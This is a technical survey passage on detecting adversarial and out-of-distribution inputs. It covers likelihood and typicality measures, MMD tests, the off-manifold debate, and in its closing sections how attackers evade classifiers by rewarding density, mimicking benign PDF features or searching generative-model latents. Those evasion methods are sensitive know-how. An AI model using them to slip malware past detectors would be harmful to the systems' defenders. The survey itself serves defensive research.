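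Likelihood can rank inputs wrongly even without an attacker. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) trained a flow model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on new CIFAR-10 images and on photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. The scores are in bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so lower scores mean higher likelihood. The new CIFAR-10 images scored 3.464 on average, and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the model rated the house numbers as more likely by an average of about 3,300 bits per image.

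The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of generative model. Averaging five separately trained flow models made almost no difference. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers, so the effect went only one way. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

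Nalisnick and colleagues traced much of the effect to contrast. The two collections have roughly the same average pixel values, but the pixels in the house numbers vary less around those averages, so the images lie nearer the middle of the model's distribution. Moving any image's pixels towards grey raised its likelihood. An attacker could increase an image's likelihood score by lowering its contrast, without making it any more like a photograph of a horse.

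### Why the densest point is not a typical one

A standard Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions shows how an input can have a very high likelihood and still be unlike the data. Its density is highest at the origin, where every feature is exactly average. But a sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squared features, each 1 on average, so the typical distance is $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 31.6. Nearly all samples lie between 29 and 34. The amount of space at a given distance grows as the 999th power of that distance, so there is too little space near the origin to hold many samples, despite the high density there.

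This suggests testing whether an input's likelihood is typical, and rejecting values that are too high as well as those that are too low. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, set out the standard definition. For a single input, the condition is

$$\left| \log p(x) + H \right| \le \epsilon$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution, which equals the average of $-\log p(x)$ over its samples. At the origin, the log density is 500 above the average. It varies among samples with a standard deviation of only about 22, so this test rejects the densest point easily.

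The house numbers are a less extreme case than the origin. Suppose the training and foreign data are both Gaussian with the same mean, but the foreign data have half the standard deviation in every feature. Their average log density is then 0.375 higher per feature, or 3.75 higher with ten features and 375 higher with a thousand. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) proves more generally that this gap grows in proportion to the number of features if, for each feature, the entropy of the training distribution exceeds that of the foreign data by more than the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how poorly the training distribution predicts the foreign data). In the Gaussian example, the entropies differ by 0.69 per feature and the divergence is 0.32. Tables used in security often have only a few dozen features, so this failure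 should be milder there than in images.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that typicality has its own weakness, because the result depends on which property the analyst checks. The test above checks the distance from the origin, but an analyst could instead check the average of the 1,000 features, which is close to 0 for nearly all samples. The origin passes that test because its average is exactly 0. A point whose features are all exactly 1 fails it badly, although its distance from the origin is a typical 31.6.

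Researchers also disagree on how much typicality explains. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports two rival accounts of the image results. One attributes them to errors in the models' density estimates, and the other to low-level features, such as texture, that very different images share. The paper's own method runs a flow model backwards and tests whether the resulting noise looks Gaussian. Several other methods correct the likelihood itself, for instance by adjusting it for how simple the image is. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that these corrections still reduce a model's information about an input to one or a few numbers.

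### Density depends on the coordinates

Better density estimates would not settle the matter. Le Lan and Dinh assume a perfect model and show that its verdict still depends on how the data are written down. If an invertible function $f$ re-expresses the data, the new density is

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

so density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together. Suppose a feature of legitimate mail runs from 0 to 1 with density $2x$. A message at 0.9 then has a density of 1.8, and one at 0.1 has a density of 0.2. Now record the cube of the feature instead. This loses no information, since anyone can take the cube root. But the density at the first message is now 0.74 and at the second 6.7, so their order has reversed. If one records the square, every message has the same density.

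Le Lan and Dinh prove that re-expressing the data in a suitable way can give every input almost any density. With two or more features, it can swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal input while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The result also applies to tests on a flow model's noise, because two models can both turn the training data into perfect Gaussian noise and still map the same attack to very different points.

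Dividing by a second density removes the dependence. If $q$ is the density of some background distribution, re-expressing the data changes $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels in $p(x)/q(x)$. Li and colleagues add that deciding whether an input came from a different source requires a ratio of this kind, which $p(x)$ alone can't supply. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the background distribution. For a spam filter, the obvious choice is spam, but a filter trained on both spam and legitimate mail already estimates that ratio in effect. If an attack evades the filter, that estimate is wrong for the attack, and a second estimate built from the same data may well be wrong too.

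In *Dynamical uncertainty geometry for nonlinear transport* (2026), a study of uncertainty about the position of objects in orbit, analysts declare a reference volume and transform it together with the coordinates, so changing coordinates does not change the ranking of points. Choosing a different reference volume can still change the ranking.

### Raw inputs or internal features

Analysts can apply most of these measures either to the raw input or to the features that a neural network computes from it. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, argue that likelihood fails on images because it is computed on pixels. They trained a diffusion model, a newer type of generative model, on CIFAR-10 pixels, and it too assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images. When they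 trained one on the features of a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images, the CIFAR-10 images received the higher likelihood.

Which network supplies the features matters a great deal. Ding and colleagues used ImageNet, a large photo collection, as the legitimate data and photographs from the nature site iNaturalist as the foreign data. They report how often a measure ranks a random legitimate image above a random foreign one, so 50 percent is no better than chance:

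| Network that supplies the features | Likelihood | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 41% | 48% |
| DINO | 87% | 88% |
| DINOv2 | 99% | 99% |

MAE and DINO have the same architecture, number of output features and training images, but different training tasks. MAE learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, while DINO learns to give similar outputs for different crops of the same image, which probably makes it less sensitive to pixel detail. The two measures differ by at most seven points on each network, but changing the network moves the result by about fifty. This supports the claim that likelihood can work. It also supports Le Lan and Dinh's argument, because the result depends so heavily on the chosen representation.

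Features can also discard the differences that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, and the features of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance from the training data was larger for a dog than for a legitimate image only 54 percent of the time.

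In another test, on ImageNet features, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. The model then fit the legitimate data worse but separated them from foreign images better. So the covariance correction that works well for newsletter length and links can hurt when the foreign data differ in a direction where legitimate data also vary a lot. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) similarly found that partly trained flow models mostly matched or beat fully trained ones at recognising foreign images.

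These experiments use natural foreign images, not attacks. When an attack slightly alters a photograph of a cat, any measure that changes smoothly with the pixels gives it almost the same score as the original. But if the classifier now labels it a truck, its features in the network's last layers must have moved to the truck side of the boundary. If they land in the middle of the truck cluster, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is small again, and the image looks like a typical truck by that measure.

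### Comparing whole sets

The Fréchet distance compares a set of attack inputs with a set of legitimate ones by their means and covariance matrices:

$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Researchers mostly use it to judge generated images, on features from an image classifier. With a single feature, it reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. The short replies and long newsletters have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.28. A set of attacks with the same two values gets a distance of zero, even if it forms a single bell curve that peaks in the empty space between the clusters. The maximum mean discrepancy, another comparison of sets, uses kernels and can detect differences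 of this kind.

Density and coverage, in a sense that also comes from research on generated images, compare sets through neighbourhoods. Draw a sphere around each of the $N$ legitimate training examples $r_i$, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and call it $B_i$. For $M$ attack inputs $q_j$,

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[q_j \in B_i], \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{some } q_j \in B_i]$$

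where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Density is high when the attacks fall where many spheres overlap. Coverage is the share of spheres that contain at least one attack.

Venkatesh and Steinbach (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Batches*, computed density and coverage on raw pixels with $k=5$, for held-out images and for attacks made from them. They used the boundary attack, which starts from an image of a different class and moves towards the original while the classifier stays fooled. On handwritten digits, density was about 1 for the held-out images and no more than 0.22 for the attacks. On images of body tissue, it was 0.83 for the held-out images and 10.12 for the attacks, which means the average held-out image was inside about four spheres and the average attack inside about 50. Like the origin of the Gaussian, these attacks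 were in a denser region than the data usually are. On abdominal scans, the attacks had higher density than the held-out images but lower coverage (0.24 against 0.34), so the two measures disagreed about which set resembled the data more.

A simpler attack, which shifts every pixel by up to a fixed amount, first raised the density of the digits and then lowered it as the shift grew. At a shift of 0.38 of the brightness range, the altered digits had the same density as real ones, so a set whose density matches the legitimate value may still have been altered. Coverage also rises with the number of inputs, so it can only be compared between sets of equal size.

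| Measure | Object compared | Data needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel norm | Input and its source | The source | Ignores meaning and all other data |
| LPIPS | Input and its source | The source and a trained network | Attacks can fool the network |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Input and individual records | All training examples | Depends on units and on $k$ |
| Mahalanobis distance | Input and the mean of the data or of a class | Mean and covariance | Assumes a single elliptical cluster around each mean |
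| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Input and its neighbourhood | A sample of legitimate data | Does not change with overall distance |
| Likelihood | Input and the learned distribution | A trained generative model | Can favour simple foreign inputs, and depends on coordinates |
| Perplexity | Text and a language model's predictions | A trained language model | Long ordinary text hides odd tokens |
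| Fréchet distance | Two sets | A sample of each | Sees only means and covariances |
| Density and coverage | Two sets | A sample of each | Attacks can score above real data, and coverage depends on set size |

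## Do adversarial examples come from a different distribution than ordinary data?

The off-manifold hypothesis is a common explanation of why tiny changes to an image fool a classifier. Training adjusts the classifier only to examples on or near the data manifold, and a small change can push an image off it, where training did not determine the classifier's output. The rival view is that classifiers also make errors on the manifold, which an attacker only has to find.

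MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, shows how the off-manifold explanation could work. The pixels along the border of its images are almost always black, with a value of 0. A simple linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results, and training changes each weight in proportion to its pixel's value. The border weights therefore keep their initial random values. Suppose 100 of these weights are about 0.05 each. They contribute nothing to a real digit's score, but an attacker who brightens those 100 pixels by 0.1 adds about 0.5 to the score, which may be enough to change the answer.

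Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that attack inputs must come from a different distribution than the training data, because otherwise the classifier would get them right. Suppose a classifier errs on 5 percent of clean images and on every attack image, and each image has one correct label. The images it gets wrong then make up 5 percent of the clean distribution and all of the attack distribution, so the two differ greatly. This holds for attacks on the manifold as well. But a defender could use this difference only by knowing the correct labels, which would make the classifier unnecessary. A practical test would therefore have to find a difference from the inputs alone.

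### Maximum mean discrepancy and the permutation test

The test that researchers have argued about most compares a set of suspect inputs with a set of clean ones. It uses a kernel $k$, such as the Gaussian kernel of the one-class models, to measure how similar two inputs are. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between clean inputs $x$ and suspect inputs $y$ is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

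where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs, and $x'$ and $y'$ are further inputs from the same sets. The value is high when inputs are more similar to members of their own set than to members of the other. The name comes from an equivalent definition. Take every function in a certain class of smooth functions, compute its mean over each set, and find the largest difference between the two means. With a Gaussian kernel, the discrepancy between two distributions is zero only if they are identical.

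Suppose the legitimate messages have lengths of 0.20, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.80, as in the earlier example of short replies and long newsletters. Four suspect messages have lengths of 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the average kernel value is 0.29 between two legitimate messages, 0.94 between two suspect ones and 0.03 between a legitimate message and a suspect one. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.29 + 0.94 − 2 × 0.03, or about 1.17.

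Analysts can use a permutation test to check whether 1.17 is larger than chance would produce. They pool all eight messages, divide them into two groups of four in every possible way, and compute the discrepancy for each division. If the suspect and legitimate messages came from the same source, the original division would be as likely as any other. Of the 70 possible divisions, only the original and the one with its two groups swapped reach 1.17, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. Analysts usually conclude that the sources differ if the p-value is below 0.05, which means they wrongly flag about 5 percent of clean sets. For larger sets, they test many random divisions instead of every possible one.

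A test's power, the share of real differences it detects, depends heavily on the kernel. If the bandwidth is much larger than the spread of the data, the squared discrepancy is roughly the squared difference between the two means divided by $h^2$. In the example, both means are 0.50, so the discrepancy would be close to zero. If the bandwidth is very small, nearly all the kernel values are close to zero, which also leaves little to compare.

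### The dispute over the test

Grosse and colleagues ran the test with a Gaussian kernel on MNIST, on Android apps described by 955 yes-or-no features, and on a small medical dataset with five features. They used four attacks. The fast gradient sign method shifts every feature by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. The saliency map attack changes a few influential features, about 20 pixels on MNIST. The other two target linear classifiers and decision trees, and the decision-tree attack changes one pixel on average. The table gives the smallest number of attack inputs, among the sizes they tried, at which all 200 repetitions of the test found a difference:

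| Data | Fast gradient | Saliency map | Linear classifier | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 50 | 100 | 10 | Not detected with 500 |
| Android apps | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Medical data | 50 | 10 | Not run | 50 |

Comparing inputs within each class reduced some of these numbers, for instance from 50 to 10 for the fast gradient attack on the Android apps. But that attack gives yes-or-no features fractional values, which no real app has, so a defender could detect it without a statistical test.

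These results show that several attacks of the time shifted the data noticeably, though harmless changes can do the same. On MNIST, the discrepancy was 0.105 between unaltered sets, 0.281 for a weak fast gradient attack, and 0.306 for mirrored digits. The one-pixel attack on decision trees gave a discrepancy of 0.1, no higher than for clean data.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the test with an attack that looks for the smallest change that works. It minimises

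$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(x')$$

where $\ell$ falls as the classifier's answer moves towards the one the attacker wants, and $c$ sets the balance between the two aims. The test found no significant difference with 100 images, and on CIFAR-10 it found none even with all 10,000 test images. The attack made no attempt to evade the test. It only made smaller changes.

In the MNIST experiment of Grosse and colleagues, the fast gradient attack could shift each of the 784 pixels by 0.275, for a straight-line distance of up to 7.7. Carlini and Wagner's attack made smaller changes, moving digits by an average of 2.05 and CIFAR-10 images by only 0.169 when the classifier had no defence. If CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, two unrelated images are about 20 apart, and their squared distance is about 384. A change of 0.169 in an unrelated direction adds only 0.03 to the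 squared distance, so it has almost no effect on a Gaussian kernel that compares whole images by their pixels.

Carlini and Wagner also found that another proposed detector worked on MNIST digits because of their black borders. It relied on directions in which the data vary little, and these were mainly the border pixels, which typical attacks brighten slightly. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border, it could not distinguish adversarial from natural images. So part of the evidence that the two differ came from the black borders in MNIST.

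A test with low power can miss a real difference, so the failure on CIFAR-10 doesn't show that adversarial and clean images have the same distribution. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the failure, then tried to fix the test. They replaced the pixel kernel with one that also compares images by the features in a late layer of a trained classifier. They chose the kernel's settings, including its bandwidths, to maximise the discrepancy relative to the standard deviation of its estimate. They tuned the kernel on one part of the data and ran the test on another, because a kernel tuned and tested on the same images would pick up chance differences.

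The remaining fault was that the permutation test assumes independent inputs. Suppose an attacker makes four versions of each of 125 images. The resulting set of 500 varies almost as much from one sample to the next as a set of 125 would. Shuffling splits the four versions between the groups, which makes the groups more alike than the original sets were. The original discrepancy then looks unusually large even if every input resembles clean data, and the false-alarm rate rises above 5 percent. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced shuffling with the wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the estimate by random numbers that are correlated from one input to the next.

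With sets of 500 images, the repaired test had the highest detection rate of the tests compared, against six attacks that could change each pixel by between 6 and 20 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Its false-alarm rate was 5.3 percent on house numbers and 4.9 percent on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. It also worked when the features came from a different classifier than the one under attack. But versions of the test that used local intrinsic dimensionality or Mahalanobis distances as features raised far too many false alarms to be valid.

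This is good evidence that the distributions differ for the attacks in the experiment, but those attacks could be much larger than the ones that defeated the original test. A limit of 6 steps per pixel permits a straight-line distance of 1.3 on CIFAR-10, nearly eight times Carlini and Wagner's 0.169. The repaired test may well detect the smaller attacks too, since they also have to change the classifier's features, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The defender also needs hundreds of suspect inputs to tune the kernel before running the test.

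### Are adversarial images improbable?

The off-manifold hypothesis implies that attack images are in low-density regions, which a difference between two sets doesn't show. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) used PixelCNN to test this implication. PixelCNN is a generative model that predicts each pixel from those before it and multiplies the probabilities to get the image's likelihood. They trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images, then attacked a classifier that was 92 percent accurate, changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255.

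To turn a likelihood into a p-value, they ranked each new image among the $N$ training images:

$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

Here $T$ is the number of training images that are no more likely than the new one. With 50,000 training images, a new image with $T = 499$ has a p-value of 0.01. Clean test images had p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. The attacks lowered the p-values, most clearly when they made larger changes to the images. The effect was smaller for the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, both of which look for small changes.

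Song and colleagues describe adversarial images as typically several orders of magnitude less likely than clean images. This gap amounts to a small difference per value, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. A drop in log-likelihood of only 0.01 bits per value makes the whole image almost two billion times less likely.

Random noise of the same maximum size also lowered the likelihood, but it didn't harm the classifier's accuracy in the same way. So a low likelihood isn't enough to make an image fool the classifier. An attack also has to move the image in a direction that changes the classifier's answer, and the likelihood contains no information about which directions do that.

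The defence built on this finding replaces each image with a more probable one nearby before classifying it. This should work well if the classifier makes errors only on improbable images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that a better attack cut the defence's accuracy in one CIFAR-10 setting from a claimed 46 percent to 9 percent. The attacker found images that the classifier still misclassified after the replacement. Either PixelCNN's probabilities are a poor guide to which images are natural, or the classifier makes errors on natural images too.

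### Errors on the manifold

Researchers can avoid estimating a density by using artificial images whose manifold they know exactly. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) generated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They attacked a classifier with pixel changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range. For each attack, they kept the letter and font fixed and adjusted the other settings until the generated image was as close as possible to the attacked one. The closest image was almost always the original. An attack that had moved along the manifold would have ended up closer to a different generated image, so these attacks must have left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found a similar result for handwritten characters, using a rough approximation of the manifold.

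The right angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any change that ignores the manifold leaves it at nearly a right angle. If six settings remain free, the manifold has six dimensions there, while the image space has 784, so a random direction has less than 1 percent of its squared length along the manifold. The experiment shows that ordinary attacks leave the manifold but, like the noise experiment, doesn't show that this is why they succeed.

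Stutz and colleagues then looked for errors on the manifold by changing the generator's settings instead of the pixels. They found some, but with much more difficulty. For real images, they had to use generative models that only approximate the manifold. They argue that these errors are generalisation errors, the mistakes a classifier makes on new legitimate inputs. They support this by showing that training on such examples improved accuracy on ordinary test images.

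*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) shows how errors on the manifold can be extremely rare and yet close to almost every input. The data lie on two concentric spheres, one for each class, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives the radii as 1.0 and 1.3. According to *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018), a search in more than 60 dimensions could find points on a sphere that the model confidently misclassified, even when it had made no mistakes on a huge validation set.

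The geometry of high-dimensional spheres explains this. Take a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and suppose the classifier errs on one thousandth of it, in a cap around one pole. Half of the sphere then lies within 0.14 of the cap, although two random points are typically 1.41 apart. In three dimensions, half of the sphere would lie within 1.37 of the cap. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only increases the distance in 500 dimensions to 0.21. A cap is the best case for the defender because, by the isoperimetric inequality for spheres, an error region of the same size but any other shape has at least as much of the sphere close to it. The paper concludes that, on this dataset, the only defence against small changes is to reduce the error rate greatly.

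All points on a sphere have the same density, so no density score can distinguish these attacks from clean data. But the result may not carry over to images. Kindermans and Staats object in *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) that points on high-dimensional spheres are not pictures or sounds, so the idea of an imperceptible change doesn't apply to them.

For real images, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, asked how much of classifiers' weakness is due to errors on the manifold. They compared an attack on pixels with one that changes the inputs of a generative model, whose outputs are supposed to stay near the manifold. They also attacked classifiers after adversarial training, which adds attack images with correct labels to the training data. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy:

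| Data | Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Generator attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | With pixel attacks | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | With pixel attacks | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | With pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

Xiao and colleagues say that on-manifold attacks succeed more often on both kinds of classifier. For standard training, this table supports the claim only on CIFAR-10. The clearer result is that training with pixel attacks gives little protection against generator attacks, and vice versa. This suggests that the two attacks exploit different weaknesses.

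The sizes of these attacks are hard to compare, because one limit applies to pixels and the other to the generator's inputs, and the generated image can be far from the original. Another experiment, on CIFAR-10, limited both kinds of change to the same straight-line distance. An attack confined to the 500 directions in which the training images vary most reduced a standard classifier's accuracy to 12 percent, while one confined to the 500 in which they vary least reduced it to 22 percent. If the high-variance directions roughly follow the manifold, attacks along it are at least as effective as attacks away from it, but a flat set of directions only crudely approximates a curved manifold.

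Kindermans and Staats reached nearly the opposite result with much more data and an exactly known manifold. They trained a classifier to decide whether a curve in a generated image crosses itself. A program computed the correct label from the curve's coordinates, so it could check whether an attack had changed that label. After training on about 66 million images, the classifier was 98.75 percent accurate on new ones. An attack on the pixels, with a straight-line distance of 0.15, reduced accuracy to 12.86 percent. When the attacker could change only the numbers that generate the curve, which kept the images on the manifold, accuracy was still 94.8 percent.

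These attack sizes are also measured in different spaces, but making the on-manifold attack larger did not make it succeed. Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes, the largest 256 times the smallest, and accuracy never fell below 94.8 percent. Larger changes often turned the curve into one that was easier to classify. Most of the on-manifold errors were on hard images, such as curves that barely cross or barely miss.

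In another experiment, they added random noise to the training images, which in effect thickens the manifold so that it includes small pixel changes. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86 to 92.84 percent. This supports the off-manifold explanation more directly than the likelihood measurements do, because they changed the training data and observed the effect on the classifier. The noise helped less when they doubled the height and width of the images and scaled up the attack to match, and they expected it to help less on ordinary photo collections too.

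The amount of training data probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. With about 33,000 training images, the curve classifier was only 89 percent accurate on new images, close to the standard CIFAR-10 classifier's 91.8 percent. When a classifier makes more ordinary errors, an attacker can find more errors on the manifold. The generative models are another likely cause, since their outputs can leave the true manifold, so some "on-manifold" attacks on photographs may be off it.

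### Which attacks differ detectably from clean data?

Attacks that shift many features by a noticeable amount are the easiest to tell from clean data. On the digits, the Android apps and the medical data, the original test needed only 10 to 50 adversarial inputs to detect them. Attacks that make the smallest possible change to a photograph are much harder to detect from pixels, but a kernel that uses a classifier's features can detect moderately small changes. Changing a single feature can leave the distribution almost unchanged, as the decision-tree attack on MNIST did. On the Android apps and the medical data, however, 50 inputs were enough to detect the same kind of attack.

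Measuring distance from the manifold doesn't help detect attacks that lie on it. A set of these attacks can still differ from clean data by containing too many hard or unusual inputs, such as curves that almost cross. A statistical test can detect that difference only if its kernel responds to whatever makes those inputs hard. These experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and mostly concern image classifiers, so it is unclear how well such tests would work for text or for today's much larger models.

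These differences are harder to detect when attacks are mixed with ordinary traffic. If a fraction $f$ of the inputs are attacks, the squared discrepancy is $f^2$ times what it would be for attacks alone, so the number of inputs needed grows roughly as $1/f^2$. If a test needs 50 inputs to detect an attack when all of them are malicious, it would need about 5,000 when one in ten is.

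## How do attackers use data or generative models to make inputs look legitimate?

An attacker who only tries to get past a classifier may produce an input unlike any legitimate data, which a density score could then expose. Some attackers therefore also try to make their inputs resemble legitimate data. They can optimize for high density directly, copy features from legitimate files, or use a generative model to produce candidate inputs.

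### Rewarding density

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, consider an attacker who has a harmful input $x^0$, such as a PDF file with malicious code, and wants to alter it so that a classifier accepts it. The classifier gives each input a score $g(x)$, which is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. An attacker who doesn't know $g$ can train a copy of the classifier on similar data and use the copy's score, $\hat g$. The attack then solves

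$$\min_x \;\; \hat g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the legitimate examples that the attacker has. The first term pushes the input towards acceptance. The second is the average kernel value, familiar from density estimation, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, so it rewards inputs that lie where legitimate examples are dense. The limit $d_{\max}$ restricts how far the altered input can move from the original, because changes cost effort and can defeat the input's purpose. A spammer who replaces too many words no longer has an advertisement.

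Suppose two altered files are both within the limit. File A has a copy score of −1.0 and an average kernel value of 0.01, and file B has −0.6 and 0.50. With $\lambda = 0$, the attacker prefers A. With $\lambda = 1$, the totals are −1.01 and −1.10, so the attacker prefers B. As $\lambda$ grows, the classifier's score matters less, and the attacker mainly tries to make the file look typical.

B may be the better choice even if the attacker doesn't care about looking typical. The copy and the real classifier learned from similar data, so they tend to agree where examples are plentiful. There are hardly any examples near A to constrain either classifier, so the real one may well reject A, especially if the copy is poor.

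Biggio and colleagues first demonstrated the attack on handwritten digits, with full knowledge of the classifier. They altered a 3 until a linear classifier took it for a 7, which stood in for the legitimate class. The changes could total at most 5,000 brightness steps, an average of 6.4 per pixel on the 255-step scale. Without the density term, the attack quickly fooled the classifier, but the image looked only faintly like a 7. With $\lambda = 10$, the attack progressed more slowly and produced a blend of a 3 and a 7 that looked more like the legitimate class.

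The second experiment used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files. Each feature was the number of times one of about 100 structural keywords occurred. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but could not remove any.

| Classifier under attack | Without the density term | Effect of adding the term |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | Nearly always evaded with 5 to 10 added keywords | Fewer successes |
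| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel | Harder to evade | Clearly more successes with full knowledge, in one setting |
| Neural network | Most attacks stalled early | More successes, with or without full knowledge |

The linear classifier has the same slope everywhere, so the most direct attack is to keep adding whichever keyword counts most towards acceptance. Adding the density term only lengthens the attack's path. The neural network's output $g$ runs from 0 to 1, and its slope is proportional to $g(1-g)$. This factor is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 but about 0.001 at 0.999. An attack that starts from a file whose output is very close to 0 or 1 therefore has almost no slope to follow, and the density term supplies one.

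These results are stronger evidence that the density term helps guide the search than that it makes up for a poor copy of the classifier. The copies in the experiment were trained on only 100 files, but the classifier under attack supplied the labels, and the copies were good. Without the density term, attacks based on them did only slightly worse than attacks with full knowledge of the classifier. Against the Gaussian-kernel classifier, the term clearly helped even when the attacker knew the classifier exactly and needed no copy.

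### Copying benign files

A simpler method is to copy the features of one benign file. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, two of Biggio's co-authors, did this in their later Mimicus study of PDF malware. Their mimicry attack copies as many of the benign file's features into a malicious one as the file format allows.

The file format limits how closely an attacker can make a malicious file resemble a benign one. Biggio and colleagues explain that adding objects to a PDF is easy, but removing them can corrupt the file. Suppose a malicious file contains four script objects, one page and no comments, while a benign file has no scripts, twelve pages and three comments. The attacker can add eleven pages and three comments to match the benign file. But the four scripts remain, and removing them might also disable the attack.

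Such a file is like the input (1,0) in the earlier two-feature example, so the defender can still reject it using the features that the attacker can't copy. Biggio and colleagues suggest drawing the classifier's boundary more tightly around the legitimate examples, which forces attackers to imitate them more fully. They expect this to cause more false alarms on unusual legitimate files.

A copied file is close to the file the attacker chose, but that file may not be in the defender's training set, and it may be atypical, like the garish party flyer in the spam example. The density term avoids this problem if the kernel's bandwidth is wide enough to cover many examples at once.

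### Searching inside a generative model

An attacker can copy keyword counts one at a time, but it is much harder to say which pixels make a photograph look real. A generative model has learned this from examples. It turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image, so the attacker can search among codes instead of pixels. If $G$ is the generator and $z_s$ is the code of the original image, one form of the search is

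$$\min_z \;\; \lVert z - z_s\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(z) \text{ fooling the classifier}$$

Every candidate is then an image that the generator can produce.

Early attacks used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. Later attacks used autoencoders and then diffusion models, as Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues recount in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026). Their attack encodes an image with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and adjusts the resulting code. Small changes to the code produce smooth changes across the image, whereas attacks that change pixels directly tend to produce fine-grained noise.

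This smoothness also seems to help the attack work on classifiers it wasn't designed for. Shaar and colleagues designed attacks on ResNet-50 and tried them on nine classifiers, including ResNet-50. The attacks succeeded 89.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 83.4 percent for the best earlier method. The advantage was larger on vision transformers, which process images quite differently from ResNet-50.

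Diffusion models start from noise and remove it in many small steps. An attacker can nudge the image towards the wrong answer at each step, while the model keeps pulling it back towards something plausible. Zhang and colleagues, whose attack replaces a single source photograph with a set of pictures of the same thing, describe the balance between these forces as a product of two distributions:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{vic}}(x)\; p_{\text{dis}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{vic}}(x) \propto \exp(-c\,\ell(x))$$

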